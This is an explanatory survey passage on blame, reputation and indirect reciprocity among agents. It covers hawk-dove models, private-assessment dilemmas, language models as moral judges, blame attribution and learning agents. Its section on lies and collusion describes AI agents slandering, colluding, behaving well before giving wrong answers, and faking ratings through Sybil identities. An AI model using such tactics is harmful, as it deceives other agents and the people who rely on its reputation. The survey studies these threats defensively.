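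Accepting an unfair offer isn't completely safe, though. In *Why we don't always punish*, participants preferred victims who had accepted one 73 percent of the time, but preferred third parties who had accepted one on another person's behalf only 45 percent of the time. Among third parties, they most often preferred those who compensated the victim, at 82 percent. An observer may therefore earn more trust by helping the dove than by blaming the hawk, although helping the dove doesn't make the hawk lose b.

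The motive for punishment is ambiguous because people can punish out of spite or a wish to dominate as well as out of fairness. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that people who helped without first checking the cost to themselves were more trustworthy, but people who punished without checking were not. *Both Loved and Feared* adds that punishing may improve the reputation only of dominant individuals, who can punish at lower cost. Others see these punishers as both formidable and likeable, so blaming can improve both an agent's reputation as a fighter and its moral standing.

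The signal also fails if hawks lose no more by blaming than doves do. A hawk that reports other hawks would gain the same trust and then exploit it. *Models of reputation-based cooperation* (Lie-Panis, 2023) shows how expressions of outrage can go wrong similarly. In this model, people use outrage to signal to a wide audience that they have made a commitment that requires some sacrifice. This can lead to dishonest displays and to people having to do more and more to appear committed. Two AI agents with the same underlying model but different private instructions may lose equally little by blaming, so blame would reveal little about either.

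### Gossip and the listener's part

Gossip is an easier way to blame, because the observer doesn't have to confront anyone. This matters most when the aggressor is strong. *Avoiding the bullies* notes that strong aggressors are very dangerous to confront and that forming a coalition against them takes coordination and communication.

With k = 0.01, a blamer in the hawk-dove example earns only 0.0025 less than a silent dove, compared with 0.14 less when k = 0.5. Silent doves would still win eventually, but much more slowly, and a small benefit from passing on news would offset that difference.

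The villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji seem to rely on gossip in this way. Bhui and colleagues report that the islanders work together every week on communal projects and share fairly in economic experiments, but generally won't pay to punish anyone in them. Gossip damages the reputation of anyone who persistently fails to contribute to village life.

Gossip only spreads a label, however, and the listener still has to act on it. In the hawk-dove game, a listener who hears that an agent always takes everything does best by yielding, so the gossip helps the hawk. But if agents can choose whom to deal with, a dove that avoids the hawk and finds another dove gets 2 instead of 0, so acting on the blame benefits the listener as long as it has other partners.

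Agents must also be able to look up a recipient's reputation when they need it. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) found that cooperation becomes much harder to maintain when they can't always do so, because free riders are harder to identify. Punishment may still be useful in such settings. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) concludes that punishment can support cooperation when observers often fail to detect defection, even though it reduces the punisher's own payoff.

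### Paying for enforcement in advance

Agents could instead pay someone else to do the blaming. In the example with V = 4 and C = 10, removing hawks raises the average payoff from 1.2 to 2. Each agent would therefore come out ahead if it paid an effective enforcer less than 0.8 per meeting, but it would prefer that the others paid.

Pool punishment deals with this by collecting contributions before anyone has misbehaved, and the enforcer can then penalise non-payers as well as aggressors. This addresses the weakness Galan and Izquierdo found in metanorms, because a missing payment is visible even in a completely peaceful population. But it doesn't guarantee a steady peace. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, strong pool punishment led to a cycle in which the strategies displaced one another, as in rock-paper-scissors.

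Lie-Panis points out that institutions depend on the same kind of cooperation they exist to secure, since people have to devote time and money to them. They can still emerge if contributing to them is an easier cooperation problem than the one they solve. For AI agents, a platform could add a small fee to every request and use the money to monitor conduct. The agents would then not have to decide whether to contribute, but the platform would need its own reason to enforce the rules fairly.

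Judging others takes resources even before anyone punishes. The norms in the previous section require someone to watch each meeting and look up the standing of those involved. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) models a donation game in which some discriminators pay for this assessment and others use the results without paying. Both behave identically towards everyone else, so their reputations are equally good. The payers therefore always earn less, whatever the norm, and die out. Assessment then loses its funding, and cooperation collapses.

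Sasaki and colleagues solve this by adding a second label. Before each round, the system marks agents who pay for assessment as "nice" and everyone else as "nasty", and discriminators help only recipients who are both good and nice. Suppose help costs the giver 1 and is worth 1.5 to the recipient, while assessment costs 0.3. Ignoring rare errors, when everyone pays for assessment, each agent earns 1.5 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 per round. A newcomer that doesn't pay gets no help and earns at most 0, so it can't invade.

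The solution needs enough payers at the start. With these numbers and a 1 percent chance that intended help fails, about 61.5 percent of possible starting mixes led to a population of payers. The regress also remains in a weaker form. An agent could pay its own fee but still help non-payers who are otherwise in good standing, and such agents can spread by drift. Sasaki and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that occasional errors in the payment stage would put these agents at a disadvantage, because they would sometimes help non-payers at their own expense.

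Observers can also reduce the work of assessment by judging fewer interactions. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) propose a norm called Staying, under which observers don't judge an agent whose partner is in bad standing. The agent keeps its previous label, so observers never have to decide whether a refusal to help was justified.

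Staying makes it much easier for cooperation to get started. Suppose helping takes 1 unit of payoff from the helper and gives the recipient 3, observers mislabel 2 percent of the acts they judge, and intended help never fails. Discriminators can then take over a population of defectors if they make up just over 1 percent of it under Staying, compared with about 35 percent under Scoring, Standing or Stern Judging. Staying also saves observers the most work in these conditions, when many agents are in bad standing. In a peaceful population, observers would still have to judge nearly every meeting.

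### Profiting from an agent's bad standing

Agents don't need others to reward them for blaming if they can profit directly from the agent they blame. On Yasawa, people sometimes steal crops from a villager with a bad reputation. The thieves often have an old grudge, and they keep the crops. The community would normally investigate a theft, but it ignores these. Bhui and colleagues call this negative indirect reciprocity. It removes the second-order free rider's advantage, because an observer that leaves the offender alone passes up a gain.

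In this model, a thief gains t and the victim loses d. Stealing from someone in good standing puts the thief in bad standing, while stealing from someone in bad standing has no effect on reputation. An agent that steals from everyone gains t at each opportunity, but others steal from it equally often. It therefore loses overall if d exceeds t.

The classic hawk-dove game lies exactly on this boundary, because a hawk that takes everything from a dove gains V/2 compared with sharing, and the dove loses V/2. Peña and colleagues' theorem imposed the same condition in another form by requiring sharing to add some value. If V = 4 and sharing gives each agent a bonus of 0.5, the hawk gains 1.5 and the dove loses 2.5, so bad standing is a real deterrent.

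Enforcement benefits the enforcer only if the target doesn't fight back. Stealing from the target in secret avoids a fight, and an AI agent might do something similar by claiming a disreputable agent's slot while it is idle. Enforcers would gain the least from punishing the aggressors most able to retaliate.

Playing hawk against agents in bad standing can restrain aggression or permit more of it, depending on how many agents are in bad standing. In a population of plain discriminators, someone plays hawk whenever at least one of the two agents is bad. That happens in about 4 percent of meetings if 2 percent of agents are bad, and in 51 percent if 30 percent are bad. Above 40 percent bad, aggression is more common than in the ordinary mix of hawks and doves with V = 4 and C = 10.

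It also depends on how easily an aggressor can restore its reputation. Bhui and colleagues consider "Mafiosos", who rob everyone but regain good standing by contributing to the community. Suppose agents never make mistakes, and failing to contribute doesn't damage an agent's reputation. If opportunities to contribute are as common as opportunities to steal, a Mafioso is in good standing half the time. Victims must then lose more than twice what thieves gain to keep Mafiosos out, so a loss of 2.5 against a gain of 1.5 isn't enough. If only a quarter of opportunities are for contributing, the loss has to be just a third larger than the gain, so the same numbers are enough.

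The threat of exploitation can enforce almost any rule, including useless and harmful ones. With those numbers, and if a quarter of opportunities are for contributing, it could make agents give up as much as 3 per contribution even if nobody benefited. Bhui and colleagues compare the mechanism to schoolyard bullying, in which people exploit victims who have no friends because they can get away with it. They expect norms to become more useful over time, because people tend to think well of those who help others and because groups with beneficial norms may outcompete the rest. Both processes could be slow or absent among AI agents that an operator has only recently grouped together.

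Negative indirect reciprocity protects agents in good standing by making it acceptable to rob the rest. Because the robbery is profitable, agents need no other reward for enforcing the rule. But they also profit when more agents lose their good standing, whether or not those agents did anything to deserve it.

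## When observers disagree, err or are deceived

An agent can lose its good standing without having done anything wrong, because observers make mistakes. Suppose they misjudge a fraction e of all acts. They then blame a hawk act with probability 1 − e and a dove act with probability e, so hawks lose b(1 − e) on average and doves lose be. Only the difference, b(1 − 2e), discourages aggression, and the stable hawk share becomes

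p* = (V − 2b(1 − 2e))/C

The table uses V = 4, C = 10 and, except in the fourth column, b = 1.

| Acts misjudged (e) | Blame that counts | Hawk share | Blame that removes hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 1.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | no amount | 0.70 |

At e = 0.5, verdicts are no better than coin flips, and the hawk share is what it would be without blame.

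Harsher blame can make up for errors, but it also takes more from doves that did nothing wrong. At e = 0.25, agents earn less on average than the 1.2 they would get with no blame, even though there are fewer hawks. Raising b to 4 removes the hawks, but false accusations then take 1 per meeting from each dove, leaving it with 1. Blame raises the average payoff only if e is below V/(C + 2V), which is 22 percent here, and this limit doesn't depend on b.

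Missed offences and false accusations weaken deterrence equally, but only false accusations hurt doves. With b = 1, the hawk share is 0.24 whether observers miss a fifth of hawk acts or wrongly blame a fifth of dove acts. The average payoff is 1.52 with missed offences and 1.32 with false accusations.

Pooling verdicts reduces errors. If three observers each misjudge an act with probability 0.1 and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But this works only if they err independently, and three copies of one language model reading the same log would probably make the same mistake.

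### The punishment dilemma

Under private assessment, where each observer keeps its own opinion of every agent, mistakes also cause disagreement.

Suppose agent A robs a dove and only agent B sees it. When B later plays hawk against A, an observer that missed the robbery sees an attack on an agent in good standing and marks B as bad. If that observer then plays hawk against B, agents that still think well of B will mark the observer as bad. An agent that justly punishes an aggressor thus looks like an aggressor to anyone who doesn't share its opinion of the target, a problem researchers call the punishment dilemma.

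A short calculation shows how fast the damage spreads. Take a population of discriminators, which share only with agents they consider good. Under Stern Judging, an observer approves of a discriminator's act only if both have the same opinion of its opponent. If a fraction x of all opinions are bad and opinions are independent, the two disagree with probability 2x(1 − x). After everyone has acted once more, the fraction of bad opinions is

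e + (1 − 2e) × 2x(1 − x)

With an error rate of e = 0.02, the share of opinions that are bad rises from 0 to 2, 6, 12, 23, 36 and then 46 percent, and settles at 50 percent. Any error rate above zero, however small, leads to the same 50 percent. Hawks and doves also get bad labels half the time, so agents can no longer learn anything from reputation.

Under a norm called Simple Standing, observers disapprove only of hawk acts against agents they consider good. A discriminator then loses an observer's approval only if it thinks badly of an opponent that the observer thinks well of. This happens half as often, with probability x(1 − x), and the share of bad opinions settles at 12.5 percent. The table compares the two norms for V = 4 and C = 10.

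| | Bad opinions | Meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either norm, one shared opinion | 2% | 0.04% | 2.00 |
| Stern Judging, private opinions | 50% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Simple Standing, private opinions | 12.5% | 1.6% | 1.92 |

In *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, Okada (2020) searched for norms that survive private assessment in the donation game. For each of four situations, an observer could label the donor good, label it bad, keep its old label or reverse it, which gives 256 norms. The population could contain discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors, and only a limited number of discriminators saw each donation.

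When help was worth 1.2 times what the donor gave up, only two norms kept cooperation stable. Under both, observers are strict about how an agent treats good recipients and lenient about how it treats bad ones. They approve if a donor refuses to help a bad recipient, and if the donor does help, they either approve or leave its label unchanged. Okada calls this leniency towards helpers the principle of generosity. It works because agents that lost some observers' good opinion by punishing someone can regain it more easily. Stern Judging collapsed under private assessment even when help was worth three times what the donor gave up.

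Okada found a second solution for cases where the recipient gains at least twice what the helper gives up. Observers approve of all help, and when an agent refuses to help a good recipient, they leave the refuser's label unchanged. An agent in good standing can therefore refuse without penalty, but one in bad standing stays there until it helps somebody. This solution works from a smaller range of starting populations than the first.

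A drawback of generosity is that it lets in agents that never punish anyone. In the hawk-dove example with Simple Standing and private opinions, an unconditional dove would earn 1.96, slightly more than the discriminators' 1.92, because it seldom does anything an observer could misread. In Okada's model, unconditional cooperators spread for a similar reason, but enough discriminators remained to keep defectors out.

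These results conflict with the advice for public reputations. Peña and colleagues' theorem requires observers to condemn a good agent that plays dove against a bad one, and Okada's solutions rule out that condemnation. Before choosing a norm, a designer therefore has to know whether observers will agree on each agent's reputation. Okada considered only donations and three strategies, so generous norms might fare differently in contests, where yielding to an aggressor can also be the safest reply.

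### Artificial agents that restore agreement

Gossip or a central registry can restore agreement among observers. A few agents with a fixed strategy may also restore it through how they treat others.

*Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) first considers public reputations. It models a population of 100 in which most members represent people and copy successful strategies. Without artificial agents, nearly all of them defected when help gave the recipient twice what the helper lost. With about five artificial agents that always discriminated, most of the population cooperated under Simple Standing and Stern Judging. When help gave the recipient only 1.1 times what the helper lost, it took about 15. Artificial agents that always defected destroyed any existing cooperation, and the rest of the population exploited those that always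 cooperated.

Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, then made opinions private. Without artificial agents, cooperation was close to zero under every norm except Scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, so observers have less to disagree about. They added a single artificial discriminator, which each member of the population met in a fraction of their interactions. Based on research into how people judge machines, they assumed that people judge this agent only by its actions.

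Occasional meetings with the artificial agent were enough for high cooperation under Scoring and Simple Standing. Under Stern Judging and Shunning, a norm under which observers approve only of helping good recipients, the meetings had to be more frequent, but cooperation then jumped to near-universal levels. The population couldn't copy the artificial agent in this model, so the agent affected cooperation only through payoffs and reputations.

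The agent helps by widening the gap between the reputations of cooperators and defectors. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) gives two reasons: the agent takes part in more interactions than any person, and people judge it differently, so its partners' conduct is easier to interpret. Once the agent reliably rewarded cooperators and refused defectors, most of the population stopped discriminating and cooperated with everyone, in effect relying on the agent to judge.

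Agreement and cooperation did not always rise together. Disagreement fell under Simple Standing and Stern Judging but rose under Shunning, where almost everyone had previously agreed that almost everyone was bad. When people judged the artificial agent by the same norm they used for each other, disagreement under Stern Judging stayed at its maximum, but cooperation rose sharply.

On a shared server, a scheduler that gives way only to well-behaved agents could play this part, but it would also concentrate risk. Pires and Santos assume that all copies of the artificial agent share one opinion, so when the agent misremembers someone's reputation, every copy makes the same mistake.

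### Language models as judges

Observers could also ask a language model for its verdict. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) presented 21 models with 43,200 short scenes in which one person helped or refused to help another. Each model was given its own earlier opinion of the person in need and had to call the potential helper good or bad.

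All but one of the models generally approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing. Most also approved of helping a bad person, but they varied in whether they approved of refusing, which puts them between Scoring and Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to Simple Standing.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations in which everyone adopted one model's judgements. With public reputations and help worth five times its cost, the norms led to these rates of cooperation:

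| Norm | Interactions in which the donor helped |
|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 96% |
| Simple Standing | 75% |
| Scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Llama 3.3 70B did best when reputations were public, but its norm led to almost no cooperation when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose norm was close to Scoring, supported only moderate cooperation but lost little of it when opinions became private. GPT-4o came close to Simple Standing, but it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good person, and this small inconsistency was enough to keep cooperation low.

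Verdicts also changed with the scene's setting and with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. These changes act like errors, but they affect some agents more than others.

When the researchers told models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all the models they tested this way shifted their norms towards Scoring. Scoring is a sensible choice for private opinions but a poor one for a central registry, where Stern Judging does far better.

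The models in this study are now old, and later ones may judge differently. The simulations also assume that everyone consults the same model and always accepts its opinion. The method should remain useful even if the results no longer hold, because anyone who plans to use a model as a judge can measure its norm in advance.

### When several agents cause the damage together

Observers of a common pool may see every act correctly and still not know whom to blame. Suppose total use above 10 units causes damage of 9, and three agents take 6, 4 and 3 units. Together they exceed the limit, though no two of them would.

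Under the Shapley value, a standard tool of cooperative game theory, each agent's blame is the damage it adds when the agents arrive one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. Here the damage always occurs when the last agent arrives, and each agent is last in a third of the orders, so each is to blame for 3.

If the first agent takes 8 units instead of 6, it and either of the others together exceed the limit, while the other two take only 7 between them and stay within it. The agent that takes 8 now triggers the damage whenever it arrives second or third, so it is to blame for 6. Each of the others triggers the damage only when it arrives second, right after the agent that takes 8. This happens in one order out of six, so each is to blame for 1.5.

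Blame in proportion to use would be 4.15, 2.77 and 2.08 in the first case and 4.80, 2.40 and 1.80 in the second. The extra 2 units would raise the first agent's blame by only 0.65, whereas they double its Shapley value.

The Shapley value can produce odd results, however. In the first case, the taker of 3 units used less than an equal share of the 10, yet it bears as much blame as the taker of 6. If the largest user takes 7 units instead, it exceeds the limit together with the taker of 4 but not with the taker of 3. The takers of 7 and 4 then bear 4.5 each, so the blame on the taker of 4 rises by half, while the blame on the taker of 3 falls to 0, although neither of these two changed its own use.

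*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) addresses a problem with judging each agent separately. In its example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish and concludes that holding back would be useless. If observers ask only what each fisherman could have changed alone, hardly anyone is to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern instead work out how much blame the group deserves, which is less if coordinating would have been very difficult, and then use the Shapley value to divide it among the members. They show that this is the only way of dividing the blame that has several desirable properties.

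This work builds on an earlier definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which takes the other fishermen's behaviour as given. Under that definition, a fisherman who catches less is less to blame. This fits the common intuition about the fisherman who takes 3 units better than splitting the blame equally does.

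Dividing blame fairly and encouraging good conduct can be conflicting goals. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, considered four requirements:

- The blame adds up to the total loss.
- Agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- Agents that contribute nothing get none.
- An agent never gets more blame for acting in a way that improves the result.

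They proved that no method can meet all four conditions. The Shapley value meets the first three but not the last. In one of their simulations, an agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. It decided when to override by using a model of what the other agent would do. It achieved the best results when this model was accurate, but it received less blame under the Shapley value with some less accurate models.

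A simple alternative is to blame each agent for the damage it could have prevented if everyone else had behaved the same. This always rewards better conduct, but the total blame can be far too high or too low. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed a compromise called average participation. For every possible subset of agents, it takes the loss they could have prevented together, splits it equally among those who matter to the outcome, and averages the results. The table applies each method to the shared resource, assuming that agents prevent damage by taking nothing.

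| Method | Takers of 6, 4 and 3 | Takers of 8, 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 1.5, 1.5 |
| In proportion to use | 4.15, 2.77, 2.08 | 4.80, 2.40, 1.80 |
| What each could have prevented alone | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 0, 0 |
| Average participation | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 1.7, 1.7 |

Under average participation, total blame never exceeds the damage, but in the second case almost 3 of the 9 units go unassigned. The agent that took 8 also receives no more blame than the agent that took 6 did, so average participation would be a weak deterrent here.

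Observers often have to estimate how agents behave, so they can again accuse agents falsely. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that Shapley values based on a best guess typically assigned agents too much blame, and more so as uncertainty grew. Using the lowest figure consistent with the evidence guaranteed that no agent got more blame than it deserved, but left much of the blame unassigned. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also divides responsibility among individual agents, in cases where outcomes depend partly on chance.

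### How far opinions should travel

Most observers see only a small part of what goes on and learn the rest from others. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied how far opinions should travel among reinforcement-learning agents whose neighbours keep changing. Each agent scores every other agent from −1 to 1 based on the conduct it sees, then averages its scores with those of all agents within a certain distance. If one of five neighbours has seen an offence and holds a score of −1, while the other four have no opinion and hold 0, all five end up at −0.2, so gossip spreads the blame to more agents but weakens it.

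An agent's training reward is its payoff from the game plus its reputation, which is the average of everyone's opinions of it. In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, regrouped at random every round, agents without reputations learned to defect. With reputations, they cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds, and how far gossip spread made little difference. Each agent met four others per round, so it soon knew most of the population first-hand.

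Reach mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples that grow back only if some are left nearby. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Observers disapproved of taking the last apples in view and of firing at agents in good standing, but not of firing at agents in bad standing. Without reputations, agents stripped the field and ended up with about 50 apples each, compared with more than 110 when they had reputations.

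When opinions reached every agent, agents gathered the most, made the apples last longest and aimed the beam most accurately at agents with bad reputations. But they divided the apples less equally and removed each other from play slightly more often. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation everywhere is removed repeatedly and has little chance to recover. Limiting gossip to nearby agents kept most of the benefits without the loss of equality.

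Even in the version without gossip, the reward included the population's average opinion of the agent. Blame therefore always lowered the offender's reward, and the experiment varied only what other agents knew about it. Gossip could matter more in a system where agents lose payoff only through how others treat them. The agents also reported their opinions truthfully, and averaging would give a liar's −1 the same weight as a witness's.

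### Lies and collusion

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists the main ways to cheat a reputation system. Agents can slander competitors, form a group that praises its own members, or build a good reputation and then exploit it. They can also abandon an identity with a bad record, or control many identities at once, which is known as a Sybil attack.

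*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a rating service for AI agents and the tools they use, which has defences against some of these problems. An agent checks another agent's score before dealing with it and rates it from 0 to 1 afterwards. Scores start at a neutral 0.5 and stay close to that until Cairn has enough evidence. One rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458, while ten lower it to 0.18. Ratings also lose half their weight every three days, so an agent needs to keep getting good ratings to maintain a high score.

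That decay also lets an aggressor raise its score by waiting. If the agent with ten bad ratings gets no new ratings for nine days, its score climbs back to 0.44.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent:

- **Slanderers** gave everyone else the lowest rating. They did almost no harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, the system condemned nearly all honest agents.
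- **Colluders** gave each other top ratings and everyone else the lowest. The system detected them as long as they were a minority, and then detection collapsed.
- **Camouflaged agents** behaved well at first and then began giving wrong answers. The system caught 95 percent of them within the simulated period and the rest when it ran for longer.

Detection also depended on how agents chose partners. When they chose at random, the system identified liars perfectly, scoring 1 on a measure that combines missed liars and false alarms. When agents dealt only with partners above a minimum reputation score, the result fell to 0.07, because no one dealt with the suspects and so no new evidence about them came in. Liars also got less work, so the low figure doesn't mean that they did more harm. But gossip is worthwhile for a dove because it helps the dove avoid aggressors, and this avoidance leaves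 observers with little evidence of whether an aggressor has changed.

Popularity was a poor measure of conduct on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents there. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes or with karma, the platform's reputation score. A second model's ratings largely matched the first's for very good and very bad comments, but less so for those in between.

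### Discarded and fake identities

The Cairn simulations did not include new identities, and Chard and colleagues call Sybil attacks a fundamental threat. Limiting the weight of a single rating offers little protection against these attacks. With Cairn's default settings, two top ratings give a new agent a score of 0.6 and enough confidence for the service to recommend it, and the agent's own operator could submit both.

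*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a decentralised system that records feedback about AI agents on blockchains. Many reviews came from accounts funded from the same original source. When the researchers removed the suspicious feedback, many agents had no valid reviews left. An operator could get round the system's one defence by funding a new account and posting reviews from it.

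One remedy for fake praise is to make it expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives ratings from payments, using 66 million transactions by AI agents worth $6.1 million. A seller's rating depends on chains of payments that link it to sellers the buyer already trusts, so fake accounts that pay only each other add nothing to it. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20 percent of everything those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. Honest newcomers presumably lack such links too, and would struggle to get a first rating.

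Blame has less effect when agents can discard their identities. If taking a new identity lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5, blame can't lower it by more than that. With V = 4 and C = 10, the hawk share then can't fall below 0.3, however severely observers judge.

The usual answer is to distrust newcomers. Suppose others play hawk against every new identity until it has yielded once. An agent that takes a new identity then loses the 2 (V/2) it would have earned by sharing, which is just enough to deter a lone hawk. Honest newcomers lose the same amount, which is 2 percent of what an agent could have earned if it goes on to have 50 peaceful meetings. An agent that an operator starts up for a single job loses all it could have earned.

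*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a human principal, the person it acts for, so that others can see which agents belong together. Reviews from agents with the same principal would count for little, and an agent could not hide its record by changing its name. Others could judge a short-lived agent by its principal's history, so it would not have to build a reputation from scratch. Blame would fall on the principal, who can decide how the next agent behaves.

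## How reinforcement-learning agents respond to reputation

An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover for itself that aggression damages its reputation and that a bad reputation lowers its payoff. Reputation can reach such a learner in three ways:

- **As something it observes.** Before acting, the agent sees its opponent's standing and perhaps its own.
- **As a change in how others treat it.** Others stop sharing with the agent or choose different partners, so its later payoffs fall.
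- **As an added reward.** The designer makes part of the training reward depend on the agent's reputation, as Wu did in the gossip experiments.

An added reward works like a fixed blame b or like guilt, because losing it doesn't depend on what others do. Worse treatment by others is harder to learn from, because it comes later and only if they have learned to tell good standing from bad.

### When delayed blame deters

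Suppose an agent robs a dove and so gets V instead of V/2. Someone sees the robbery with probability q. If so, the robber loses L in its next meeting, and after each meeting its bad standing persists with probability s. Learning algorithms usually value a reward that comes one step later at only a fraction γ of the same reward now. This fraction is the discount factor. The expected loss is γqL from the next meeting, γ²qsL from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to γqL/(1 − γs). Robbery doesn't pay if

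V/2 < γqL/(1 − γs)

With V = 4, the immediate gain from aggression is 2. If q = 0.5, L = 1 and s = 0.8, the expected loss is 1.6 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so aggression is worthwhile, but 2.4 at γ = 0.99, so it isn't. The gain and the loss are equal when γ is about 0.95. If observers see only 40 percent of robberies, the loss stays below 2 for every γ below 1, so aggression is worthwhile however patient the agent is.

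Discounting also weakens the contrite system, in which a robber regains good standing by yielding once. In this system q = 1, L = V/2 and s = 0, so the loss is γV/2, which is always less than the gain. With a sharing bonus of 0.5 for each agent, the gain is 1.5 and the loss is 2.5γ, so robbery brings a net loss once γ exceeds 0.6. The same reasoning gives the condition for stable helping in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, γ > c/b, because an agent that refuses to help saves c now but misses help worth b in its next meeting.

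In practice, γ usually applies to each action rather than each meeting. With γ = 0.99 per action and five actions between meetings, the discount factor per meeting is 0.951. The expected loss from robbery is then 1.99, which is again slightly less than the gain.

Even when the condition holds, a learner may not discover that restraint is better. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next situation. If an agent can't observe its own standing, the meeting after a robbery looks the same as the meeting after sharing, so the estimate leaves out the delayed loss however large γ is.

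*The Reciprocity Gradient* uses the term "influence attribution problem" for the difficulty of tracing how an agent's action affects its later reward through other agents. The action changes what observers think of the agent, which changes how later partners behave, which changes the agent's reward. Agents trained with standard methods often end up cooperating with everyone or with no one. The paper proposes calculating how reward depends on each link in this chain, including the rules others use to judge, instead of treating other agents as a black box.

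### Aggression without reputation

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a 2017 paper from DeepMind, studied learning agents that had no reputations. In its Gathering game, agents collect apples and can tag a rival with a beam to remove it from the game for a while. They learned to tag rivals often when apples were scarce and less often when apples were plentiful. When how often agents fired the beam changed during training, it almost always increased.

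Agents were also more aggressive when conflict did more damage, the opposite of what happens in the hawk-dove game. In that game, a hawk that starts a fight may be injured itself. In Gathering, the agent that gets hit is removed from play, and the longer it is gone, the more apples are left for the agent that fired.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes a related game in which some agents kept rivals away from part of a shared resource.

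### Why learners fail even with a good norm

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a reputation system is enough to make Q-learning agents cooperate. Ten agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each could give up 1 to give its partner a larger benefit. They met at random 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes. The researchers supplied the norm, Stern Judging, and a central observer used it to label the agents, with one error per thousand labels, so the agents had to learn only how to respond to the labels.

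The reinforcement-learning agents mostly learned to defect. With a benefit of 5, they cooperated about as rarely as under a norm that labels everyone bad. With a benefit of 10, cooperation reached only 40 percent. Models in which agents imitate successful peers predict 70 to 75 percent cooperation under the same norm with a benefit of 5.

The agents' discount factor was 0.99 and c/b was only 0.2, so they were patient enough to cooperate if others rewarded good standing. But early in training, agents act more or less at random, so a good label brings nothing, while defecting saves 1 immediately. Once everyone has learned to defect, a good label remains worthless, so defection is an equilibrium even under an excellent norm.

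The labels also have no built-in meaning. Agents can cooperate with those labelled "good" and refuse to cooperate with those labelled "bad", or do the reverse, and either convention works if everyone follows it.

In one of two remedies they tried, Anastassacos and colleagues replaced some learners with fixed agents that always cooperated with good partners and refused bad ones. With a benefit of 5, the remaining learners switched to cooperation once fixed agents made up about 20 percent of the population, a share that was the same for populations of different sizes. Learners adopted the fixed agents' strategy rather than cooperating with everyone, because Stern Judging penalises those who help bad agents.

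The condition for delayed blame explains the threshold. Suppose fixed agents make up a share f of the agents a learner meets, and everyone else defects. Losing good standing then lowers the learner's expected payoff in the next meeting by 5f, while refusing to help saves 1 now. Helping is the better choice if 0.99 × 5f > 1, so f must be above about 0.202. In a population of ten, a learner has nine possible partners, so f is about 0.11 with one fixed agent and 0.22 with two, which is enough.

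The other remedy was to change the reward. Each agent's reward combined its actual payoff with the payoff it would get from meeting a copy of itself, which favours cooperation because a defector would do badly against its copy. This raised cooperation to 75 percent at most. Nearly 90 percent of agents learned to respond to labels, but some rewarded the label "good" and others rewarded "bad". The two remedies worked much better together. With the changed reward, 5 percent fixed agents were enough for at least 90 percent cooperation.

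Cooperation was much harder to learn when agents also had to learn the norm. In this version, a randomly chosen agent judged each meeting and got no reward for doing so. Without help, cooperation failed again. Even when half the population were fixed agents, the learners cooperated only 30 percent of the time. Adding the changed reward raised this to 80 percent, and the agents usually settled on the Scoring norm.

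The learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* did better, but those in one simulation had an easier task because they automatically refused bad partners and had to learn only whether to help good ones. A good label could then become valuable as soon as a few agents began to help.

### Rewarding agents for a good reputation

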